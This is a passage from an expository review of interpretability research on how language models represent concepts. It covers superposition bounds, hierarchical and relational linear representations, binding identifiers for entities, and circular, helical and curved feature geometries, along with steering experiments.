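If the decoder may be non-linear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover the strengths of m features when at most k are active at once. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering long lists that are mostly zeros from a few measurements. From all the lists of feature strengths that could have produced the activation, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If the feature vectors are suitably chosen, this list is exactly the right one.

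A linear decoder has to read each feature with one fixed dot product. The new theorems show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for this, and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The constant factor in each bound depends on ε.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors. Each feature gets a vector of random signs, scaled to length one, which also serves as its probe. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of random signs, so it is very likely close to zero. With enough dimensions, we can make all of the roughly m²/2 dot products smaller than ε/k. At most k active features can then disturb a reading, each by less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε. For a million features, with ten active and errors below 0.5, this construction needs roughly 22,000 dimensions.

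The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every possible choice of vectors, including those in which a feature's probe differs from its representation vector. The proof uses an m-by-m table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. Since all the information passes through d dimensions, the table has rank at most d, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most d rows. A theorem by Alon says that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some probe must respond to a wrong feature by more than ε/k. The same holds for any moderately large subset of the features, so every such subset contains a pair that interferes in this way. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for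 some probe to respond this strongly to at least 2k wrong features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active pushes the probe's reading off by more than ε, which contradicts the assumption that the probes work.

The next table starts from a million features with ten active, and compares the effect of adding features with the effect of activating more of them at once. It shows how each expression grows, leaving out the unknown constants.

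| | k from 10 to 20 | m from 1 to 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear decoding, k log(m/k) | +88% | +6% |
| Linear decoding, necessary: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | +189% | +6% |
| Linear decoding, sufficient: k² log m | +300% | +5% |

With either kind of decoder, a layer needs few extra neurons to represent a larger total number of concepts, but many more to allow more concepts to be active at once. This is especially true for a linear decoder, where for large k the number of neurons needed roughly quadruples each time k, the number of active concepts, doubles.

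A rectifier does not remove the gap, although it was useful in the plane. It makes the readings more accurate but cannot reorder them, so if a threshold separates active from inactive features after the rectifier, another threshold already separates them before it. The lower bound therefore still applies to telling which features are active, even if each probe has a bias and a rectifier. This case is relevant to neural networks because a single neuron in the next layer can compute no more than such a probe.

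The k² factor comes from the worst possible input, in which all the interference has the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculates that if the feature directions are random, most of the interference cancels on a typical input, and on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for linear decoding. In the example with a million features and ten active, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 dimensions for a failure rate of 1%, if there is no other noise. Trained networks probably fall between the two cases. Their inputs are not chosen to be as bad as possible, but their feature directions are not random either, and the interference from related concepts that occur together may have the same sign.

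These theorems remove an objection to the linear representation hypothesis, because they show that a layer with a few thousand dimensions can in principle store far more concepts than it has dimensions, in a form the next layer can read. But they show only that suitable vectors exist, not that training finds them, and nobody knows the values of m and k for a real language model.

A network that stores many features can't necessarily do much with them. Shi and colleagues discuss a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute new features from pairs of old ones, such as "red and round" from "red" and "round". The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But if a network of fixed depth and numerical precision must be able to compute any chosen list of such combinations, the length of the list can grow at most slightly more slowly than the square of the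 width. The limit is therefore much tighter for an ontology whose concepts have to be combined than for a list of labels.

### Superposition in trained language models

Superposition first attracted attention as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. These neurons are common in language models, but they are weak evidence for superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and you rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron will respond to both features, but the directions will still be perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and concludes that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

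Shi and colleagues describe a more specific finding from a 2023 study by Gurnee and others of Pythia, a family of language models. In the early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of its parts. Superposition predicts this pattern, in which neurons are ambiguous individually but not together. But Gurnee and others did not try to show that there were more features than neurons, and the compound might be a combination of finer features that each have their own neuron.

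The broadest evidence comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which treated each token as a feature and examined the unembedding vectors of four families of open models. The models represented the whole vocabulary, using vectors that overlapped. When many vectors share a space, their average squared overlap is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so Liu and colleagues predicted that doubling a model's width would halve the error from interference. In real models, the error was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1.

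More than 50,000 token vectors must overlap in a few thousand dimensions, because they cannot all be perpendicular. It is less certain that concepts overlap in the same way. The measurements cover only the output end of the model, while most of the evidence for linear concepts comes from the middle layers. A matching exponent also does not show that interference causes the error. Sparse autoencoders list millions of directions for middle layers, but the experimenter sets the length of the list, so it is not a count of the model's features.

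If the middle layers do use superposition, it is harder to tell which concepts a network relates to each other. In the three-feature example, a neuron that reads the first feature also has a connection of −0.5 to the second, even if the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such accidental connections a central problem in explaining a model as a whole, and not only its behavior on one example.

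## How networks represent kinds, relations and which property belongs to which object

An ontology needs more than a set of separate concepts, even if a layer can store a million of them as overlapping directions. It also has to include relations between kinds (every dog is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal) and between individual things, such as a country and its capital. The network also has to represent which property belongs to which object, so that if a story mentions two dogs, it can track which one is brown.

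### Kinds within kinds

Researchers can find a direction for gender by subtracting "king" from "queen", but they can't find one for "animal" this way because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore extend the theory of the causal inner product from pairs of words to kinds. They call one kind subordinate to another if every word in the first also belongs to the second, as with "mammal" and "animal".

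They also require that steering with the animal vector make animal words more likely without favoring mammals over birds, or dogs over cats. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of concepts. Steering raises each word's logit by the dot product of the steering vector with that word's vector, so this dot product must be the same for every animal word, and "cat" counts as an animal exactly as much as "dog" does. For all other words the dot product is zero, given a suitable choice of origin.

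This common value gives the animal vector a definite length as well as a direction. Park and colleagues then prove that, if such vectors exist, the mammal vector equals the animal vector plus a part perpendicular to it. For example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1). The table gives their dot products with the vectors for three words.

| | animal | mammal | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
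| dog, (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sparrow, (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| frog, (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Steering with the animal vector raises all three logits by 1, so the odds among the three words stay the same. Steering with the mammal vector raises only the logit for "dog". The mammal and bird vectors have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the animal vector. Three alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a triangle, and larger sets form the corners of its higher-dimensional equivalent.

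Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They used 593 noun kinds and 364 verb kinds from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and fitted each kind's vector to 70% of its words. For the noun kinds, the dot products of the other 30% with their kind's vector were close to the predicted value on average, while those of random words were close to zero. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the dot products of the held-out words also fell to about zero.

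They also used a vector to steer the network from "plant" towards "animal". This changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation was about 1.2 in both cases, so many individual mammal–reptile pairs shifted, in opposite directions that canceled out on average. The vector acts on the last layer, where each shift is its dot product with the difference between two word vectors. The experiment therefore measures the same vectors again, and does not test whether the network's earlier computation uses these kinds.

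### Right angles between made-up categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the LessWrong post that questioned the earlier orthogonality results, makes the same objection to the hierarchy results. It applied Park and colleagues' code to five "kinds" made of unrelated objects and found the same right angles. Joy was perpendicular to sadness, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. Animal categories formed the same shapes even when random vectors replaced the trained ones.

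The post explains this with a language of six words and a model with six dimensions. Whitening, which the causal inner product requires, makes the six word vectors perpendicular. We can group any three words, such as the first three, into a made-up kind. With the lengths that the theory prescribes, the kind's vector is the average of its words' vectors, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). A subkind that contains only the first word has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the kind from the subkind gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), whose dot product with the kind is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The dot product is zero for any kind and subkind, so in this language the right angle is not evidence about meaning. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can make their vectors only approximately perpendicular, and the result holds only approximately.

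Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this with a control that replaced each kind's parent with a random kind, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues reply that the right angles had to disappear. If a random vector r is nearly perpendicular to the child's vector c, the dot product of c − r with r is roughly −r · r, which cannot be zero. If c and r have equal length, the cosine of the angle between c − r and r is about −0.7.

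In another, more informative control, the researchers estimated each kind from its own random 70% of words, so a subkind's words were no longer all included in its parent's. The cosine moved to around −0.2 with shuffled word vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. Only the real vectors produced kinds that also matched words left out of the fitting, and similar vectors for sibling kinds such as mammal and bird. So the vocabulary does group by kind, even though a right angle between two concepts is poor evidence for it.

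Word statistics may be enough to produce this grouping. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the main directions of variation in static word2vec embeddings separate the broad branches of WordNet first, then the finer ones. The same pattern appears in language models, and it does not require concepts to be exactly perpendicular. The hierarchy is therefore good evidence for the first premise of the ontology argument, that concepts correspond to structure in the activations, but not for the second, that the network built this structure itself.

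### A lattice of attributes

Park and colleagues treat a kind as a set of words. People also think of kinds in terms of the attributes their members share. Birds, for example, have feathers and lay eggs. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) adds these attributes using formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that starts from a table of objects and attributes, such as the small one below.

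| | has feathers | hunts |
|---|---|---|
| sparrow | yes | no |
| eagle | yes | yes |
| wolf | no | yes |

A concept in this theory is a set of objects and the set of attributes they share, where each set determines the other. For example, sparrow and eagle share "has feathers", and eagle and wolf share "hunts". Any two concepts have a *meet*, which contains the objects that belong to both, and a *join*, the narrowest concept that includes both. The meet of feathered things and hunters contains only the eagle, and their join contains all three animals. A lattice is an ordered collection in which every pair has a meet and a join.

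To connect the table with a language model, Xiong gives each attribute a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if the dot product of its vector with the direction exceeds the threshold, which places it on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region that lies on the required side of all their boundaries. This extends the linear representation hypothesis from single features to operations like "and", and makes it possible to derive which kinds contain other kinds.

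Xiong proves that a lattice always results, but this is a standard theorem once the table is fixed, and it holds even for a table filled in at random. Evidence is therefore needed that the model's vectors give the right table and the right hierarchy. Xiong tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on WordNet concepts, using attributes that another language model, GPT-4o, had proposed and filled in. Predictions were scored by F1, which combines accuracy and completeness and has a maximum of 100. Predictions of single attributes scored 78 to 83 for animals, plants and food, and 70 to 75 for events and cognition, while random directions scored 45 to 50. Predictions of which concept contains which were less accurate, with a best score of 77, for animals.

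The set operations did better than a baseline that averaged the two concepts' vectors, but Xiong's examples raise doubts about the meets. The join of "dog" and "wolf" sensibly includes "predator", "canine" and "mammal", but the top candidates for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" are "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. The formula may be partly responsible, because it gives the meet the lower of the two concepts' scores on each attribute. If birds score high on feathers and low on hunting, and predators the reverse, their meet scores low on both, even though an eagle is a bird and a predator and has both attributes. The attribute scores are therefore the more reliable result. Like the tests on Gemma-2B, they show that researchers can read a hierarchy from the vectors, but they don't show that the network uses one.

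### Relations as maps from one thing to another

Paris is the capital of France, not a subkind of it. The oldest proposal for representing relations like this is that each one is a fixed vector, so adding the "capital" vector to the vector for "France" gives the vector for "Paris". This cannot work for every relation, because many subjects can share one object. If adding the same vector to the vectors for two trumpeters gave the vector for "trumpet" both times, the two trumpeters would need identical vectors.

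Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, consider a more flexible form:

object = W × subject + b.

The matrix W can discard whatever is irrelevant to the relation. Suppose a musician's vector has one coordinate for the trumpet, one for the guitar and one for birthplace. Two trumpeters born in different places could then have the vectors (1, 0, 7) and (1, 0, 3). A matrix with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) maps both to (1, 0), which keeps the instrument and drops the birthplace. If W leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the constant difference.

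The subject vector comes from a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, and the object vector comes from the last layer, just before the model names the object. The computation between them is complicated and non-linear, but Hernandez and colleagues approximate it with a linear function, as a tangent approximates a curve. They measure how much each number in the object vector changes when they slightly change each number in the subject vector, and average the resulting matrices over eight examples of the relation. They then multiply the average by a constant, because it underestimates the changes. The facts therefore come from the network's own computation rather than from a trained probe. A linear regression fitted to the same number of examples did worse.

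Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. The map did worst on relations whose objects were names of people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly in one layer. For example, GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers for more than 6% of them. Lee and colleagues list country and capital among the relations with a linear representation in GPT-J, and company and chief executive among those where researchers found none. The names of countries and their capitals occur together in text more often than those of companies and their chief executives.

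The researchers also inverted the linear map to edit facts. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", they used the inverse to compute a change to the subject vector and added it while the model was running. Across relations, the success of such edits had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the map's output matched the model's. So where the map is accurate, it also describes something that affects the model's answer.

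The maps can recover facts that the model gets wrong in its output. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top answer was correct in 2% of 11,891 cases, while applying the relation's map to the subject's vector gave the correct answer in 54%.

*Is a kind of* can be treated as another relation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) maps the vector of an instance or subkind at an earlier layer to the vector of its kind at a later one. This lets it cover names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", an instance of "baseball player", while Park and colleagues' method works only for single tokens.

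Half of a list of 47 relations is a good deal of relational structure, but the network does not store a separate matrix for "is the capital of" alongside its concepts. W summarizes what many layers do when a prompt asks for a capital. A map from countries to capitals does not by itself provide one from capitals back to countries. W also returns a single vector for each subject, which suits relations with one answer, such as a country's capital, better than those with several, such as the cities on a river.

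### Why a plain sum loses the bindings

All these facts about countries and musicians are in the weights, since the model learned them in training. A text can also state facts that the model has never met, for instance that a certain square is red. A plain sum of concept vectors, which could not tell us whether the dog chased the cat or the cat the dog, has the same trouble here:

"red square, blue circle" = red + square + blue + circle
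"blue square, red circle" = blue + square + red + circle.

The two sums are equal, so the color of the square can't be computed from them. This is the binding problem. We could give every combination, such as "red square", its own vector, but 100 colors and 100 shapes would then require 10,000 vectors, and the vector for a red square would have no systematic connection to the one for a red circle.

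A better repair treats one part of each combination as a role and the other as its filler. Here the shapes can be the roles and the colors the fillers. To bind them, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products, written red ⊗ square. Then we add up the tables. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and blue and circle both (0, 1). They can share numbers because colors and shapes have separate spaces. The sums are now different:

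| | red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle | blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ circle |
|---|---|---|
| first row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| second row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

To find the color of the square, we take the dot product of each row with the square's vector, (1, 0). The first sum gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue. If the role vectors are not perpendicular, we need separate vectors to read them, just as we needed separate probes for the cat and happiness features. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

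The table is still a list of numbers and the activation is still a sum, so this scheme is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. It adds the claim that the vectors in the sum are themselves built from parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that neural networks in general work like this, and shows that several familiar findings would follow. Replacing one particular subject with another would change the activation by the same vector in every sentence, because the rest of the sum stays the same. Linear probes would also work, because reading a filler out of its role is a linear operation.

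The paper first fitted filler-role sums to small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When the sum replaced the network's activation, the output was correct 99.97% of the time. The paper then fitted sums to the activations of language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, taken at the final period of sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef." The sums accounted for more than 60% of the variance, and for more than 90% in models designed to produce sentence vectors.

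The evidence from the small networks is strong, since their output depended on the replaced activation. The evidence from language models is weaker. All the sentences had the same structure, and the researchers chose the roles in advance. An alternative model that assigns an unrelated vector to each combination of word and slot would fit the sentences used for fitting at least as well, because filler-role sums are a special case of it. A good fit therefore shows that the slots contribute separately to the activation, but not that "chef" as subject and "chef" as object are built from a common part.

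Shapes also work poorly as roles when the text mentions two squares. In "a small red square and a large blue square", all four properties would be bound to "square", and we couldn't tell which size goes with which color. We need roles that stand for the objects themselves, whatever their properties.

### Identifiers for objects in a text

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found something similar in a language model. They told the model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. A transformer has a separate residual stream at each token, so Alice and France do not have to share one vector, but the model still needs some way to connect them.

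The researchers proposed that the model adds a *binding identifier* to each vector. The vector at "Alice" would contain a part for Alice and a mark for the first pair, and the vector at "France" would contain a part for France and a matching mark. To answer a question about Alice, the model would retrieve the country whose mark matches hers.

To test this, they averaged the difference between second-pair and first-pair vectors over many texts, so that the particular names and countries canceled out. Adding this difference to a first-pair vector and subtracting it from the corresponding second-pair vector should swap the two identifiers and change nothing else. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model then gave answers that matched the original text.

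| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| between the people | 0% | 1% |
| between both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of identifiers reversed the answers, and exchanging both restored them. Random vectors had almost no effect. Swapping the vectors' positions in the text also had little effect, so the identifier is not simply the token's position. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and identifiers from one task worked in others. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism.

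Identifiers of this kind could help with Chalmers's problem that we cannot tell from a list of active concepts which propositions a system represents. Propositional probes are meant to read out whole facts. Such a probe has to find a person at one token and a country at another, then use the binding information to join them. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) counts these probes among the research on binding.

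Later experiments examined the contents of the identifiers more closely. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and changing the activations within it changed the bindings. Zhou examined how the activation at the end of the question changes when the question is about a different entity, such as Bob instead of Alice in "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear".

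The activation changed in nearly the same way whatever the names were. In models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the change for new names had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the average change from other texts. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts, the direction of the change also reversed, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93. The activation therefore indicated "the second fact" rather than "Bob". To separate the order of facts from the order of names, Zhou used texts like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear". Carol is the third name but the subject of the second fact, and in at least 96% of cases the activation was closer to the typical one for the second fact.

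Zhou then took the average change from first to second fact and added it to the model's representation of a question about the first fact of a new text. If the model represents facts by their order, it should now give the content of the second fact, even though the vector came from texts with other names and foods. Across all possible switches between four facts, this worked in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. Order of mention is unlikely to be the whole mechanism in every model, because the success rates differ widely and order explained only 29% of the relevant variance in Gemma. According to Zhou, *Mixing Mechanisms*, an earlier study of how models retrieve bound entities, found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where other mechanisms take over.

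### Where objects are in a described scene

Order of mention can distinguish a cup from a book, but an ontology of a room should also include their spatial relations. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a three-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is not surprising because the sentence contains the word for it.

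If the relations fit together like directions in a room, "left" should be the opposite of "right", and "above and to the right" should be the sum of "above" and "right". In the full activation space, the results were mixed. At layer 24, left and right scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means exact opposites, but above and below scored 0.45, and in front and behind scored 0.11. For diagonals in a plane, the cosine between the sum of the two directions and the direction for the combined relation averaged 0.40, far above chance but equivalent to an angle of 67 degrees.

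When the researchers kept only the three dimensions along which the relations varied most, the average cosine for the same diagonals rose to 0.99. This shows that part of the model's activations resembles a map of the room, and that most of the difference between "above and right" and "above" plus "right" lay in the dimensions they removed.

Tehenan and colleagues then steered the model along these three dimensions and asked where the object was. The model's answers were correct in 74% of cases overall: 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They inserted the vector just before the model answered and counted any answer containing the right word as correct, so a vector that merely made the word "above" more likely would have passed. Showing that the model had moved the object would require asking about a third object and checking that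 its relation to the first had changed too.

### Objects as distinct from properties

A feature such as "red" can apply to any number of things. To represent an object, a network needs something that distinguishes two things with the same properties and keeps identifying the same thing when its properties change.

Binding identifiers come close to meeting the first requirement. They contain no information about color, country or name, and swapping them moves a property from one owner to another without changing the property or the owners. A list of labels could not do this, and the interventions show that the model's answers depend on the identifiers.

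The same identifiers are reused in every text. The vector that marks Bob in one story marks a different person in the next, so it works more like "the former" or "the latter" than like a name. On Zhou's account, it may not even pick out a single object. The addresses are numbered by fact, so Alice and Bob share one if they eat the same apple in the same sentence, and if Bob appears in two facts, something else has to establish that he is the same person. Well-known individuals have a more lasting representation. The vector for Miles Davis leads to the trumpet whenever the model has to name his instrument, whatever the text. But this evidence concerns his properties, and a detailed enough bundle of properties would explain it as well as a representation of the individual would.

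The evidence so far is less favorable for the second requirement. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave models texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes found no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes in the residual stream of the final token. The information may be spread over many tokens, with the model assembling what it needs when asked a question, as it does with Alice and Bob. In that case, no single vector would contain the inventory of a scene, and a probe on a single activation could not find it. By contrast, networks trained on board games do keep a running record of the whole board.

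## Concepts represented as circles and curves instead of single directions

The experiments on kinds and relations mostly tested for directions, or for the flat subspaces that directions span, but some features do not fit on a single direction. A well-studied example is the days of the week, whose representations form a circle. Lee and colleagues count this circle as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

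### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features automatically. They took the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped similar ones, and examined the part of each activation that a group accounted for. In both models, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group, and the months in another. GPT-2 also had a group for the years of the twentieth century.

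Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle, 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). To get from Monday to Tuesday, we add (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same vector to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which turns back towards Wednesday instead of reaching Friday.

No nonzero vector can take the representation of every day of the week to that of the next day. If adding a vector v always gave the next day, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v, and therefore v, would be zero. The same is true of any concept that repeats in a cycle, whatever shape its representation has in the network.

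A rotation by 51.4 degrees maps each day to the next. Its matrix has the rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62). "The day after" therefore fits the formula that Hernandez and colleagues tested for relations, object = W × subject + b, where W is the rotation matrix and b is zero. The relation is a linear map, although the difference between one day's vector and the next is not constant.

Averaging points on the circle also fails. The average of Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the center of the circle, in a direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, the average of January and July is the center, and so is the average of February and August.

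To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days correctly and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. The researchers then moved the named day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

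So the circle contains most of what these models use to identify the day in the prompt, but this doesn't show that they find the answer by rotating the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and others as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle for the calculation.

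### Numbers on a helix

The evidence that a model calculates with a curved representation is better for addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number *a* is approximately a weighted sum of nine quantities, which are *a* itself and its horizontal and vertical coordinates on each of four circles. The circles complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call their four-circle version a helix.

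The number 37 is seven tenths of the way around the circle of ten, at the same point as 7 and 17. Adding 25 moves this point another five tenths, to twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths, so the last digit of the sum is 2. On the circle of a hundred, the point moves from 37 hundredths to 62 hundredths, which gives the full sum, 62. The straight part of the helix is still necessary to distinguish numbers such as 30 and 130, which are at the same point on all four circles.

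Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by replacing the activation at the first number of one addition problem with the activation from another problem, or with an approximation of it. They measured how much this raised the logit of the other problem's answer. In GPT-J, the real activation raised it by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21. An approximation using the nine dimensions along which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

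The helix of the sum also appears at the last token, just before the answer. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices of the two numbers to this token, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. How the blocks combine two helices is still unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but could not isolate this step. The helix does not capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine dimensions of greatest variation, by 5.16 to 6.65.

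### Distance along a curve

Circles and helices are manifolds, which here means curves or curved surfaces along which the values of a feature lie. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines when distances along such a curve reflect distances between the values. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two. For the years of a century, for example, the distance is the number of years between them. Each value has its own vector of length one, and nearby values have nearby vectors.

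Suppose that for two values a small distance d apart, the cosine between their unit vectors is about 1 − cd², for some constant c. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, or about 2cd² here, so a small step of size d between values moves the vector by about √(2c) × d. Adding up these steps, the length of any path along the curve is √(2c) times the distance it covers in the feature. The straight-line distance between the vectors of values far apart doesn't measure their distance in the feature this way, because the line cuts across the curve's bends.

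GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve in almost perfect order, but the distances along it are not proportional to the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues obtained a close fit, with a correlation of 0.99, by measuring time on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are almost five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. A model trained on recent text may plausibly separate recent years more finely, but the researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed. With enough freedom to rescale the years, any curve that has them in the right order would fit.

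Modell and colleagues also suggest why a network would represent a simple quantity as a curve in several dimensions. If three values lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no linear threshold can pick out the middle one, but a threshold on the second coordinate can if they lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The curve lets the next layer compute more with a weighted sum.

A production model seems to use curves to represent a quantity that is not given in its input. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, but it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the token lengths and represents the running count on low-dimensional curves. Families of sparse features divide each curve into stretches, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond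 to particular locations.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line from one value to another passes through activations that no input produces. Goodfire demonstrates this with a small network trained on "mountain car", a simulation of a car in a valley. The network receives an image and a push to the left or right, and predicts the next image. Its activations for different positions of the car form a curve, with neighboring positions next to each other. When the researchers moved the activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled, or the car jumped to a different place because the line had crossed another part of the curve.

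*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment in more detail. The curve nearly closes on itself, so positions at opposite ends of the valley have similar activations. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the curve and distances between the network's beliefs about the car's position, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated these beliefs from how close an activation was to the average activation for each position. Because both sets of distances came from the same activations, the predicted images are better evidence.

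Their tests on Llama 3.1 8B avoid this problem by using the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. The prompts were questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The table shows how well the distance between two answers' activations matched the distance between the corresponding output probabilities.

| Answers | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
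| days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbors. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the model's outputs change in the natural order. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than straight lines did.

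Sarfati and others (2026) found a similar effect when a small Llama model read a long list of random numbers and predicted the next one. To do this, the model had to estimate the numbers' average and how widely they varied, and these estimates lay on curves in activation space. Steering the average in a straight line also made the model's predictions more spread out, whereas steering along the curve left the spread almost unchanged.

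### What lies between the days

A researcher who fits a smooth curve through seven points, one for each day of the week, chooses what lies between them. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where gradual changes in the activation naturally cause gradual changes in the probabilities. Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2 and found that the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. The regions of low sensitivity formed seven spokes running outwards from the center of the circle, one through each day.

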